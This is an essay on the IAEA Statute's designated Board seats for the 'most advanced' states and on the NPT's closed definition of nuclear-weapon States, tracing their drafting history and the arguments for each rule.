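# Seats and Status Allocated by Technological Advancement in the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

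## What the two rules say and what they grant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), nearly all states have renounced nuclear weapons, while five keep theirs. Both the IAEA and the NPT give some states a higher standing based on technical achievement. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its governing Board for the members "most advanced" in atomic technology. Under the NPT, only states that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon States.

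### The agency and the treaty

The IAEA began as a proposal that President Dwight Eisenhower made to the United Nations in December 1953 for an agency that would allot nuclear material to peaceful uses. Its founding treaty, the Statute, took effect on 29 July 1957, and by September 2026 the agency had 182 member states. Part of its work is assistance. For example, Angola works with the agency on cancer treatment, farming, water management and radiation protection, according to allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member* (2026). The rest is mainly safety standards and safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks to verify that nuclear material has not gone to weapons. Inspectors may enter sites under safeguards, examine the data and question staff to account for the material there.

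Two bodies of member states govern the agency. The General Conference meets once a year, and every member has one vote. It elects part of the 35-member Board of Governors, admits new members, approves the budget or sends it back, and votes on amendments to the Statute. On most other subjects it can debate and recommend, but it decides only what the Board refers to it. The Board approves safeguards agreements, judges whether states have complied with them, drafts the budget and controls the staff, whose head, the Director General, works under the Board's authority. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition, records that British diplomats have called the Board "the Agency's highest policy-making body". The Statute, however, makes the Board's authority subject to its responsibilities to the General Conference.

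The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists 191 parties as of July 2022, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nuclear-weapon States promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. Non-nuclear-weapon States promise not to make or acquire such weapons, and accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Every party keeps the right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament.

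### Article VI.A: who sits on the Board

Article VI.A of the IAEA's *Statute* determines the Board's membership. Its present wording dates from December 1989, and a 1999 amendment to it still lacks the acceptances needed to enter into force.

Each year, at least sixty days before the General Conference meets, the outgoing Board names the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The Statute counts the production of source materials, meaning uranium and thorium in the forms from which nuclear fuel is made, as part of that technology. It also divides the world into eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. If an area has no member among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that area. States chosen by either route hold designated seats.

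The article does not set the number of designated seats at thirteen. The number can range from ten, if the ten most advanced members come from all eight areas, to seventeen, if they all come from one area and the Board has to add a state from each of the other seven. It is thirteen when the ten come from five areas and the Board adds one state from each of the other three. A designated member therefore need not be among the thirteen most advanced in the world. The leading state in an area with little nuclear technology can hold a seat while the world's eleventh or twelfth most advanced state holds none because its area already has a member among the ten.

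The Statute defines enriched uranium, source material and special fissionable material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium), but it has no definition of advancement and no rule for weighing reactors against uranium mines or research laboratories. The outgoing Board judges which states are most advanced. Its members include the states that hold designated seats at the time, and nothing in Article VI keeps them from voting on the new list.

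The General Conference fills the other 22 seats by election. Twenty belong to particular areas:

| Area | Elected seats |
|---|---|
| Latin America | 5 |
| Western Europe | 4 |
| Africa | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 |
| Far East | 1 |
| North America | 0 |

Two more seats are each open to three areas. One goes to a member from the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, or the Far East; the other goes to a member from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, or South East Asia and the Pacific. The Statute requires the General Conference to elect members with due regard to equitable representation of the areas, and does not make advancement a criterion.

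To stand for an elected seat, however, a member must belong to an area group. The states in each group decide whom to admit, and Mayhew counts twelve members that belong to none. Kazakhstan tried to join a group for about thirty years, and the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 General Conference.

Designated and elected seats also differ in how long a state can keep them. Designation lasts one year, and the Board may renew it without limit. Election lasts two years, and half the elected seats fall vacant each September. The IAEA (2025) announced eleven new members for 2025–2027, and Angola was among those that won seats for 2026–2028. A state that holds one of the twenty area seats may not win re-election to that category for the next term. The paragraphs on the two floating seats do not repeat this bar. In 1977 the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, protested that no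 other international organisation had such a restriction and that it put elected members at a disadvantage to designated ones. In 1969, when the Board was smaller, the United States had remarked that the Board had "11 de facto permanent members".

A designated seat is therefore more secure than an elected one, despite its shorter term. A designated member must qualify again every year, but it may do so indefinitely, and the test concerns technology alone. In June 2026, when the Board designated the most advanced states for 2026–27, the European Union objected that Russia, a designated member, was violating the sovereignty of another IAEA member. The EU nonetheless acknowledged that the decision rested on Article VI.A.1, in a statement published by its diplomatic service, EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026). It had made much the same protest a year earlier, in EEAS's *EU Statement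 at the IAEA Board of Governors* (2025). Article VI.A.1 has no criterion of conduct under which such an objection could succeed.

### Article IX.3: who is a nuclear-weapon State

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon State in a single sentence at the end of its paragraph on entry into force. The term covers any state that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Five states meet the definition: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China.

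To count as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state must have made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Building a bomb without testing it would not be enough, but exploding a device described as an engineering tool would, because the definition includes any "other nuclear explosive device". The cutoff fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so the list was closed before any government signed.

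Neither condition depends on a state's present capability. A nuclear-weapon State that dismantled its arsenal would still be one under the treaty, since nothing can undo a past explosion. A state that built its arsenal after 1966 would join as a non-nuclear-weapon State, however large that arsenal was. *Understanding the Text of the Treaty*, a commentary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-governmental organisation, points out that India, Pakistan and Israel therefore cannot enter the treaty as nuclear-weapon States. The phrase "nuclear-armed state" is useful for any country that has such weapons, whatever its legal class. The date of joining makes no difference either. France and China stayed out of the treaty until 1992, then entered as nuclear-weapon States because they had tested weapons in the 1960s.

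### What a designated seat confers

A designated member has the same single vote as an elected one, and neither has a veto. The Board settles most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, and the budget by a two-thirds majority. Designation adds continuity, since the member can expect to be present for every decision.

The Board approves the safeguards agreements that every non-nuclear-weapon State in the NPT must conclude with the IAEA. It may also add to the substances that count as source material or special fissionable material, which extends the rules that use those terms to the added substances.

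The Board's most serious power is to act against states that break the rules. Inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the case to all members, the United Nations Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not act within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off assistance and demand the return of materials and equipment. It can also recommend that the General Conference suspend a persistent violator's membership rights, which requires a two-thirds vote of the Conference.

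The Board can demand information without making a formal finding. On 10 June 2026 it passed a US-drafted resolution directing Iran to account for its enriched uranium and give inspectors access. According to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026), the vote was 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China hold designated seats, but these carry no veto, so neither could block the resolution alone, as it could have in the Security Council. Niger won its seat in September 2025 and its term ends in 2027, while Russia and China can vote on future Iran resolutions for as long as the Board keeps designating them.

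The Board also appoints the Director General, for four years, with the approval of the General Conference. Babel's *Rafael Grossi became the Director General of the IAEA* (2023) reported that none of the 35 members objected when Grossi won a second term. That term runs to December 2027. A state that won an area seat as often as the Statute permits would alternate two years on the Board with two years off, while a designated member has no required gap. If the Board kept to four-year intervals, the elected state would vote on every appointment or on none, depending on the year it started.

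### What nuclear-weapon status confers

The five may lawfully keep their arsenals under the NPT because Article II, which bans making and acquiring nuclear weapons, applies only to non-nuclear-weapon States. No sentence in the treaty gives the five a right to these weapons. Their relevant duty is in Article VI, which requires all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament but sets no date for disarming. NTI adds that the parties need only pursue the negotiations, not complete them, and that the preamble puts an easing of international tension and a growth of trust ahead of the elimination of arsenals. Defenders of the five can fairly reply that negotiating in good faith is still a duty. But without a deadline, a breach of Article VI is harder to identify than a breach of Article II, which a non-nuclear-weapon State would plainly commit by building a bomb.

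The treaty also requires safeguards, under Article III, on all nuclear material in all the peaceful activities of a non-nuclear-weapon State, anywhere in its territory. It places no such duty on the five nuclear-weapon States, though they may invite the IAEA in, since the Statute lets the agency apply safeguards to any state's activities at that state's request. Parties may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon State for peaceful purposes only under safeguards, but Article III attaches no such condition to supplies for the five.

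Finally, the treaty cannot be amended without the consent of all five. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon State in the treaty and every other party that sits on the IAEA Board on the day the text goes out to the parties. The same states must then ratify the amendment before it can enter into force for anyone. Any one of the nuclear-weapon States or these Board members can therefore block a change at the vote or at ratification. NTI reports that analysts generally agree these requirements make amendment virtually impossible, and it doubts that the treaty would survive an attempt.

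This clause gives a veto over amendments to the nuclear-weapon States and to Board members that have joined the treaty. A nuclear-weapon State holds its veto permanently, an elected Board member for two years at a time, and a designated member for as long as its designation lasts. India, which the Board designated in 1973, had not joined the treaty, so its seat gave it no say over the NPT.

The two rules are otherwise legally separate. The Statute does not mention nuclear-weapon States, and it does not give a state a seat for having a bomb. In 1969 Pakistan proposed making the nuclear-weapon States permanent members of the Board in their own right, arguing that if any states could claim permanence, they could. Mayhew found little support for the idea among the other delegations.

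### Three kinds of rule

Article VI.A.1 of the IAEA Statute is a ranking rule, which gives standing to the top few states on a scale and which the Board applies afresh each year. Article IX.3 of the NPT is a cut-off rule, which gives standing to states that did something before a fixed date. A threshold rule applies to any state that passes a fixed level at any time. The Statute has one for unpaid contributions, under which a member loses its vote once its arrears reach the sum due for the previous two years. The NPT's definition would also be a threshold rule if it had no cut-off date, and any state that made and exploded a device would then become a nuclear-weapon State on the day it did so.

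Going by their wording, a threshold rule should give standing to more states as the technology spreads, while a cut-off rule cannot. The effect of a ranking rule is harder to predict because it depends on relative position. A state may build reactors for decades and gain nothing if the states above it build as fast, but a state that overtakes one of the ten should take its place, provided the Board notices and acts.

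Governments outside the favoured groups have long cared whether status based on nuclear capability changes as that capability spreads. Spain told the IAEA Board in 1987 that various states had made progress in nuclear energy and now wanted more responsibility, and that ignoring this wish might be dangerous. The NPT's text answers most of the question, though it leaves open whether states that missed the treaty's cutoff date could gain in practice what it denies them in law. The IAEA's text settles very little, because the Board names the most advanced members every year and could replace several of them or none.

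## The case for seating the most advanced states on the IAEA Board

Supporters of the designated seats base their case on the work the IAEA's founders had in mind. The agency was going to receive nuclear material from the few states that had it, pass it to states that wanted it, send out experts and inspect the results. It could do little of this without the suppliers, and it would need them every year. If the suppliers sat on the Board only in rotation, the Board would sometimes make decisions about material and expertise whose owners had no vote. Supporters conclude that the suppliers should keep their seats for as long as they remain suppliers.

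Italy gave a short version of this argument in 1969, when the Board was reviewing its own composition. As Mayhew records, Italy held that the Statute's drafters had combined geographical representation with a practical requirement that the leading nuclear states take part "directly and continuously" in the agency's work. Belgium had claimed more bluntly in March 1956 that the producers of source material, "without whom there would be no Agency", should have seats "as a right accruing to them as producers". Belgium's argument is about what producers deserve and would hold even if the agency could manage well without them on the Board, whereas Italy's is about what the agency needs and can be tested against what the agency went on to do.

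### From contributors to "most advanced"

How much the agency would need its suppliers depended on whether it would hold nuclear material itself, and American plans on this point changed twice. Eisenhower had proposed something like a bank, which would draw material out of the nuclear powers' stockpiles. David Fischer, who took part in the negotiations and later became a senior IAEA official, recounts what followed in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). After the Soviet Union dismissed the plan in 1954, the United States began to consider a clearing house instead, which would handle requests without taking custody of the material. In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks and pledged 50 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in low-enriched form. The United States then moved partly back toward the idea of a bank. The diplomats who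 settled the Board's membership in early 1956 therefore had reason to expect that the agency would hold its own stocks.

They already had a draft to work from. During 1955 the United States had negotiated with the United Kingdom, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and, later, Portugal. The last five of these had entered the talks as uranium producers. The draft, which Washington circulated in August 1955, provided for a Board of sixteen in three classes:

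- five designated members that contributed the most technical assistance and nuclear material;
- five more designated members from among the principal producers of nuclear material;
- six members elected by the General Conference, with regard to geography, to states outside the other two classes, and to what each could offer in services, equipment, facilities and information.

According to Fischer, eight countries were to share the five producers' seats, and the draft had to name them because some uranium output figures were still secret and certain countries had to be included for an acceptable political balance. Israel remarked that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

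Forty of the 84 governments that received the draft sent comments. Many accepted that the largest contributors should have assured seats, but some, especially developing countries, worried about the producers' class. Burma foresaw a "monopoly", and Denmark "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Egypt argued that countries claiming a seat for superiority in atomic energy and in the production of nuclear material should have to prove that superiority. This was a fair demand, but the secrecy about uranium made it hard to meet.

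In February 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the original eight governments, and the twelve worked in Washington for eight weeks. They considered proposals for a Board of between 16 and 24 seats. According to Fischer, India proposed the formula that prevailed. It worked like the present Article VI.A.1, with eight areas and the same clause on source materials, but it started from the five "most advanced" members instead of ten. Two more designated seats went to uranium producers, chosen from Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal, and one to a supplier of technical assistance. No state could hold one of these three seats two years running. The General Conference would elect ten members. Five of the eight areas had no member among the top five and so received a seat each, which brought the total to 23. The twelve governments adopted this text in the *Draft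 Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956) on 18 April.

A change in wording matters a good deal for the functional argument. The 1955 draft gave the leading seats to the states that contributed most to the agency, while the 1956 formula gave them to the most advanced states, whether or not they contributed anything. A government with excellent reactors and no interest in sharing them would have had a very good claim to a leading seat under the 1956 formula but none under the 1955 draft. A defender can answer that in 1956 the advanced states and the likely contributors were mostly the same countries. That was probably true, but nothing in the Statute ensured that it would remain so.

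Delegates came to call the result a "delicate balance", and the twelve who had drafted it defended it at the conference on the Statute, which opened in New York on 20 September 1956 with 86 states by Mayhew's count and 82 by Fischer's. The rules of procedure, which the twelve had also drafted, helped them by requiring the approval of two-thirds of the participating states for any amendment and barring new amendments after 2 October. That day, governments proposed three amendments on the Board. The Philippines wanted the General Conference to elect members to the seats reserved for uranium producers and the supplier of technical assistance, but it did not press for a vote. Liberia proposed a ninth area, so that Africa and the Middle East would each have an elected seat, but the proposal failed. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for a guarantee of two elected seats for Africa and the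 Middle East, which the draft treated as one area. Mexico warned that Latin America would then demand the same, and the amendment failed.

A South African delegate recalled in 1961 that the vote on this last proposal had been a tie, and that the twelve had agreed beforehand to defend their compromise. The New York conference therefore left the formula unchanged, though half of those voting on the most popular amendment had wanted to change it.

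### Why uranium mining counted as advancement

The phrase "including the production of source materials" counts mining as advanced technology, which is odd. Fischer observes that the uranium-producing countries were able to get their own product into the text, where the drafters might have chosen a measure such as the number of reactors. Five of the twelve countries in the talks had entered as producers, so they were well placed to do this.

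South Africa had the most to gain from a permanent seat, and *An elemental force*, by the historian Gabrielle Hecht (2012), describes its strong lobbying for one. The government knew that opposition to apartheid might keep it from winning an election, which a designated seat did not require. Its uranium contracts with the United States and the United Kingdom would also soon run out, and it hoped to influence the market in which it would have to find new customers. Hecht concludes that South Africa won the seat for Africa and the Middle East because of its uranium. In *Nuclear impacts*, Macfarlane (2012) summarises Hecht as arguing that South Africa had mines but no nuclear facilities, and that uranium mining counted as nuclear in 1957 because this was convenient.

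Fischer's account supports the outcome, since the twelve understood from the start that South Africa would take that seat. It fits less well with one part of Hecht's explanation, that the Suez crisis made South Africa more acceptable than Egypt or Israel as the area's representative. The twelve had adopted their text by April 1956, and Israel, Britain and France did not invade Egypt until 29 October, after the New York conference had finished. Suez may have eased South Africa's designation in 1957, but it cannot explain the wording. Australia also benefited, having taken part in the negotiations since 1955 as a producer, and the twelve expected it to hold the seat for South East Asia and the Pacific. Four decades later, Fischer noted that Australia still held the seat although it had no nuclear power plants, and that Indonesia, with three research reactors to Australia's one, might one day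 challenge it.

The clause still has a respectable functional justification. In 1956 uranium was scarce, governments expected to turn to the IAEA for it, and an agency that planned to distribute uranium would benefit from the advice and goodwill of the countries that mined it. On this reasoning, the clause belongs in the Statute for as long as the IAEA deals in uranium, or at least regards mining as part of the nuclear industry.

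The agency soon stopped treating uranium mining as nuclear for other purposes. Hecht uses "nuclearity" to mean whether people treat a thing as nuclear, and she traces how mines lost that status. The IAEA's 1968 safeguards document left mines and ore-processing plants out of its definition of a principal nuclear facility, and its 1972 document left uranium ore out of "source material". Producers, prominently South Africa, had lobbied for the exclusion because uranium was easier to sell without inspections. By then South Africa had other nuclear facilities and no longer needed its mines to qualify as a nuclear country. But it still depended on foreign supplies, including highly enriched uranium for its research reactor SAFARI-1, according to *Into the Cold War*, a history that covers South African uranium mining.

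Mining could therefore help a state gain a seat on the Board while its mines were not subject to the inspections that the Board oversaw. It is hard to defend both positions on functional grounds. An earlier article by Hecht argues, according to the summary in the bibliographic database IsisCB, that the IAEA never separated technology from politics in practice, and the history of this clause supports her argument. Fischer also noticed that the formula refers to "the technology of atomic energy" without mentioning peaceful uses. In theory, a state with a large weapons programme and no civilian one could qualify.

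### The first Board

The job of naming the first designated members fell to a Preparatory Commission of eighteen states, made up of the twelve drafters and six others that the New York conference had elected. It had to name thirteen. The General Conference then elected ten, and the Board of 23 had its first meeting in Vienna on 4 October 1957, under Pavel Winkler of Czechoslovakia, as IAEA's *The Board of Governors, 1957-1973* records. Mayhew gives the full membership:

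| Route to the seat | Members in 1957 |
|---|---|
| Five most advanced | Canada, France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States |
| Most advanced in an area without one of the five | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
| Uranium producers, by turns | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| Supplier of technical assistance, by turns | Sweden |
| Elected by the General Conference | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Korea, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, Turkey |

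The top five states could easily have met Egypt's demand for proof. By the end of 1952 the Soviet Union and Britain were starting work on their first nuclear power plants, and Canada was running a large research reactor. In 1955 France published its method for recovering plutonium from spent fuel, a technique that other governments were still keeping secret. Canada and France had no nuclear weapons in 1957, which is decent evidence that the drafters were considering technology in general rather than simply reserving seats for states with the bomb.

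The area leaders' seats are harder to justify by technology alone. Norway and the Netherlands had built a reactor together that began operating in 1951, yet neither could claim a designated seat as an advanced state, because Britain and France already represented Western Europe. South Africa, which had mines but no reactor, did have a claim. This result works against the aim of seating the states with the most to offer, and makes sense only if each region should also have a permanent voice, which is why Italy's defence had to appeal to geography as well as need.

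Belgium's case also suggests that the Board was not designed around the agency's need for material, since such a Board would have given a major uranium supplier a continuous seat. Belgium had supplied the most important uranium of the early years, and Hecht notes that the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb came from the Belgian Congo. Yet Belgium shared a seat with Portugal in alternate years. Portugal held it in 1957, leaving Belgium as the only one of the twelve drafters without a seat on the first Board.

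Of the twelve states that negotiated the IAEA Statute, Fischer counts nine that could expect to stay on the Board indefinitely and three (Belgium, Portugal and Czechoslovakia) that would serve every other year. Japan was the only country outside the group with a lasting designated seat. A charitable explanation is that a functional Board needed these states, since the United States had picked its negotiating partners for their uranium or expertise. But Fischer gives a plainer motive. Governments thought it important to secure a permanent place on the Board because its decisions seemed likely to affect the growing nuclear programmes of many states. Both motives would have favoured nearly the same countries in 1957, so it is difficult to say how much each counted.

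### India as critic and as seat-holder

At the March 1956 session where Belgium asserted the producers' rights, India warned that domination of the Board by a few industrial countries would create a colonial situation in the atomic age. India also opposed the powers the Board would have over countries receiving the agency's help. It tried to postpone discussion of safeguards until the agency was running, and it opposed safeguards on natural uranium, which it planned to use in its CIRUS reactor. In New York its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected to a clause allowing the agency to require states to deposit surplus plutonium, saying it would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the countries that accepted the agency's help.

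India wrote the formula used to designate thirteen of the first Board's 23 members, including India itself. Its scheme made South Asia an area of its own, separate from the areas of Japan and Australia, so India had only to be more advanced than its immediate neighbours. India sat on the Board again in 1963, and in 1969 it welcomed Italy's account of the Statute's philosophy.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem. India had complained about a Board in the hands of a few industrial countries, and its formula gave five of the ten lasting seats to leaders of areas that the industrial powers did not already represent. A country that expects a powerful Board to meddle in its nuclear programme also has good reason to want a permanent vote there. But India's approval in 1969 is weak evidence for the functional view, because India was a beneficiary. Italy also had an interest, since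 it had sat on the Boards of 1957 and 1963 as an elected member and its 1969 proposal would have created four more designated seats.

### Votes and cooperation

If the functional view is right, the Board could not sensibly take some decisions without the advanced members' votes. The agency's need for their help is not enough to support this view, since a state can help an organisation without sitting on its governing body.

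The argument for seating advanced states began with nuclear material, but the Board had little say over it. Under the Statute, the agency may request only material that a member has already said it is prepared to make available. The Board could not compel a member to supply more, so suppliers did not need a vote to protect their stocks. At the end of the New York conference, the United States offered 5,000 kg of uranium-235 and promised to match what other countries gave before July 1960, but it then mostly bypassed the agency. Many members of Congress preferred to supply partners directly so that the United States could choose the recipients and apply its own safeguards. By the end of 1959, the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. It held a designated seat on the Board throughout this period. Fischer writes in *Looking back* that by 1957 none of the four main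 tasks Eisenhower had in mind in 1953 was likely to be carried out soon.

A supporter of the seats can reply that the United States might have given even less without one, or might never have joined. This reply has some force. Members were obliged only to pay their share of the costs, so the agency could not compel the advanced states to contribute more, and the Statute could not enter into force until certain specified states had ratified it. The founders had to make membership attractive, and an assured seat did that. But an inducement to join matters much less once a state has joined, so this reasoning explains why the seats were offered in 1957 much better than it explains why a state should keep its seat decades later.

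Expertise, too, mostly reached the agency without passing through the Board. The founders expected the agency to provide help through "Agency projects", each of which the Board would examine for usefulness, feasibility and safety. Governors from countries that had built reactors would have been valuable judges of these. But few projects of any size were proposed, and even when Mexico and Yugoslavia bought power reactors under this procedure, the manufacturers supplied the plants and fuel directly and the agency's part was a formality. Most help came instead through the technical assistance programme, which sent out experts, trained staff and supplied equipment. Voluntary contributions funded the programme, and the agency soon decided that the programme's agreements did not need the Board's approval case by case.

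Safeguards are different because the Board itself decides on them, down to the appointment of inspectors, and a supplier has a real stake in the vote. In 1956, American officials doubted whether the United States should join the agency without effective safeguards. Under most of its bilateral agreements, the IAEA was expected to take over inspections eventually, and in the 1960s the agency's safeguards usually began this way, when the parties to such an agreement asked for them. A supplier that hands over its inspections has to trust the rules, and will trust them more readily if it helped write them and is sure of a vote on any proposal to relax them.

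The most advanced states were not all defenders of strict inspection. In the Washington talks, India and France had opposed safeguards on source material, and the Soviet Union had tried to limit the agency's responsibilities and budget. The United States, Britain and Canada had led the resistance to these positions. All six became designated members. Their seats ensured that the governments with nuclear industries would argue out the rules among themselves and live with the result, a more modest benefit than expert guardianship but a useful one.

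Advanced states also had limited voting power on the first Board. The thirteen designated members held a majority of the 23 seats, but they included both Cold War camps and seldom had reason to vote as a bloc. The five most advanced members could neither pass nor block anything by themselves. The Soviet Union, clearly one of the most advanced states, complained in 1961 of the "automatic voting majority" of the Western powers and their allies. Its real protection was a provision it had proposed itself, under which the Statute sends questions of international security to the Security Council, where it had a veto.

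Although it was outvoted, Moscow stayed on the Board and attended every meeting, which is close to what Italy meant by participating "directly and continuously". An agency that inspects nuclear industries works better when the governments with the largest ones hear each case and have to state a position on it. That is a good reason to seat the United States and the Soviet Union every year, but a weaker reason to seat Brazil or South Africa every year and Belgium only every other year. The argument also ties the seat to a state's present importance, so a member whose cooperation the agency no longer needs should give up its seat to one whose cooperation it does need.

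## The case for a fixed date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A designated seat on the IAEA Board can, in principle, pass from a state that falls behind to one that overtakes it. The governments that wrote the NPT wanted to prevent such changes in nuclear-weapon status. The nuclear-weapon States differed from other states in having exploded a nuclear device, and the treaty was meant to stop more states from doing the same. Supporters of a closed list therefore wanted a status that states could not earn through later achievements.

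### Why an open list would reward testing

The case for a fixed date begins with the treaty's two sets of duties, one for nuclear-weapon States in Article I and one for all other states in Article II. A government cannot tell which article binds it unless the treaty says which states belong to which group. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water did not need to divide states this way because it put the same obligations on every party. Shaker, a member of Egypt's delegation to the Non-Proliferation Treaty talks, makes this point in his history *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980).

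If the treaty had defined a nuclear-weapon State as any state that had exploded a nuclear device, with no cutoff date, a test would have freed a party from Article II and from compulsory safeguards on its civil nuclear material, and given it a veto over amendments. Other nuclear-weapon States could also have helped it make nuclear weapons, because Article I does not stop them from helping one another to do so.

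Without a fixed date, a government could have gained these advantages in several ways. If it had not yet joined the treaty, it could have delayed ratifying until it had a bomb. Britain raised this danger on 5 July 1966 in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), the body in Geneva where governments negotiated the treaty. If it had already joined, it could have given three months' notice of withdrawal, tested a device and rejoined on better terms. In 1968 a State Department analyst warned that countries could lawfully come close to a bomb under the treaty, then withdraw and quickly finish the job, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), an introduction to declassified American papers. Even a party that tested in clear violation of Article II would then have become a nuclear-weapon state, to which Article II does not apply.

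A cut-off date in the past closes all these routes, since nothing a government does from then on can change its group.

The reward probably mattered less than this argument suggests. A state that fears its neighbours wants the weapon itself much more than a legal title to it. The American papers describe India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, as unwilling to give up the option of a bomb with China and Pakistan on India's borders, and a better legal category probably would not have changed her mind. The closed list is more useful after a violation. A party that tests is still bound by Article II years later, so other governments can go on demanding that it give up its weapons. Under an open definition, they would lose the legal basis for that demand as soon as the test succeeded.

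There is also a reasonable case for a definition with no cutoff date. A state that tests outside the treaty is not bound by Article I's ban on transferring nuclear weapons. An open definition would let it join as a nuclear-weapon State and accept that ban, whereas a fixed date lets it join only as a non-nuclear-weapon State, a status its test has shown it does not want. For anyone who thinks further proliferation is inevitable, this is a strong reason to keep the list open.

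The drafters thought the spread of nuclear weapons was likely without a treaty, though not inevitable. In March 1963 President Kennedy spoke of a possible world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states. A month earlier, a secret Defense Department study had named eight countries that would probably be able to make nuclear weapons within ten years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*. By 1968 there were 23 candidates in the US Senate's hearings on the treaty, headed by Australia, Canada, West Germany, India, Italy, Japan and Sweden, as Firmage records in *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). With so many candidates, a treaty that left its list of nuclear-weapon states open might have given lawful status to more of them than the drafters could tolerate.

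The candidates were also watching one another. The American papers describe a "chain reaction" in which Pakistan would not support the treaty because India would not, and Argentina and Chile held back because of Brazil. For such a government, the promise is worth making only if its rivals cannot later join the nuclear-weapon states. This is a better reason for closing the list than the argument about reward, because it appeals to the interests of the states that were giving something up. The committee's records partly support this. In 1967 a delegate told the ENDC that the non-nuclear states had themselves played a decisive part in setting the aim of preventing any increase in the number of nuclear-weapon States. A speaker in the UN General Assembly's main committee on disarmament had treated it as agreed that any increase would raise tension and the danger of war (*First Committee, 1431st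 Meeting*, 1966).

### From "possessing" to "exploded"

The division of states into two groups predates the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for a treaty in which states with nuclear weapons would promise not to hand over control of them, and states without them would promise not to make or acquire them. The resolution did not define the two groups, but at the time there was little doubt about which states belonged to each.

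The United States and the Soviet Union, which jointly chaired the Geneva committee, then tried several wordings. Shaker's history sets them out:

| Text | Who belongs to the nuclear group | Base date |
|---|---|---|
| US draft, 17 August 1965 | A state "possessing independent power to use nuclear weapons" | Left blank |
| Soviet draft, 24 September 1965 | A party "possessing nuclear weapons" | None |
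| US amendments, 21 March 1966 | A state "controlling nuclear weapons" | Left blank |
| Identical US and Soviet drafts, 24 August 1967 | A state that has "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device | 1 January 1967 |

The idea of a base date came from the United States, though Washington had not initially chosen one. The Soviet draft had neither a date nor a separate definition, and Britain criticized these omissions in July 1966. A specific date first appeared in the text that the two chairmen put forward together. It was in Article VI of the August 1967 drafts and moved to Article IX in January 1968, with the definition unchanged.

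Before 1967, the wording had more to do with West Germany than with the next country to test. The United States was considering a multilateral force, a nuclear fleet that NATO allies would own and run jointly, and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty that would rule it out. The phrase "independent power to use" suited the American position because an ally sharing a force whose use Washington could veto would not have had that power. The word "possessing" was too broad for the American position. Britain's second complaint about the Soviet draft was that a state with mere custody of nuclear weapons might count as possessing them. American weapons were stationed in several allied countries, so a loose reading could have made the hosts nuclear powers. Custody stopped mattering once the definition required a state to have manufactured the device.

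In 1965 India's delegate objected to the term "non-nuclear States" because some countries had large civil nuclear programmes but had chosen not to build weapons. The Americans accepted the point and changed the terms to "nuclear-weapon State" and "non-nuclear-weapon State" in March 1966.

Donald Brennan, an American strategist, argued in 1967 that the best criterion for nuclear-weapon status was a government's decision to make or otherwise possess a nuclear explosive, and that an actual test was a worse one. A country can indeed have a usable bomb without testing it, but a treaty with a cut-off needs events that outsiders can date, and a government's decision is very hard for them to date. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate in Geneva, saw at least four kinds of state: the superpowers, other powers with some nuclear weapons, countries that could build them, and countries that plainly could not.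 In February 1966 she doubted whether one treaty could cover such different situations. Her categories described the world better than the two that the drafters adopted, but they would have required someone to judge each country's capabilities and to judge them again as they changed, as the IAEA Board does every year for its designated seats.

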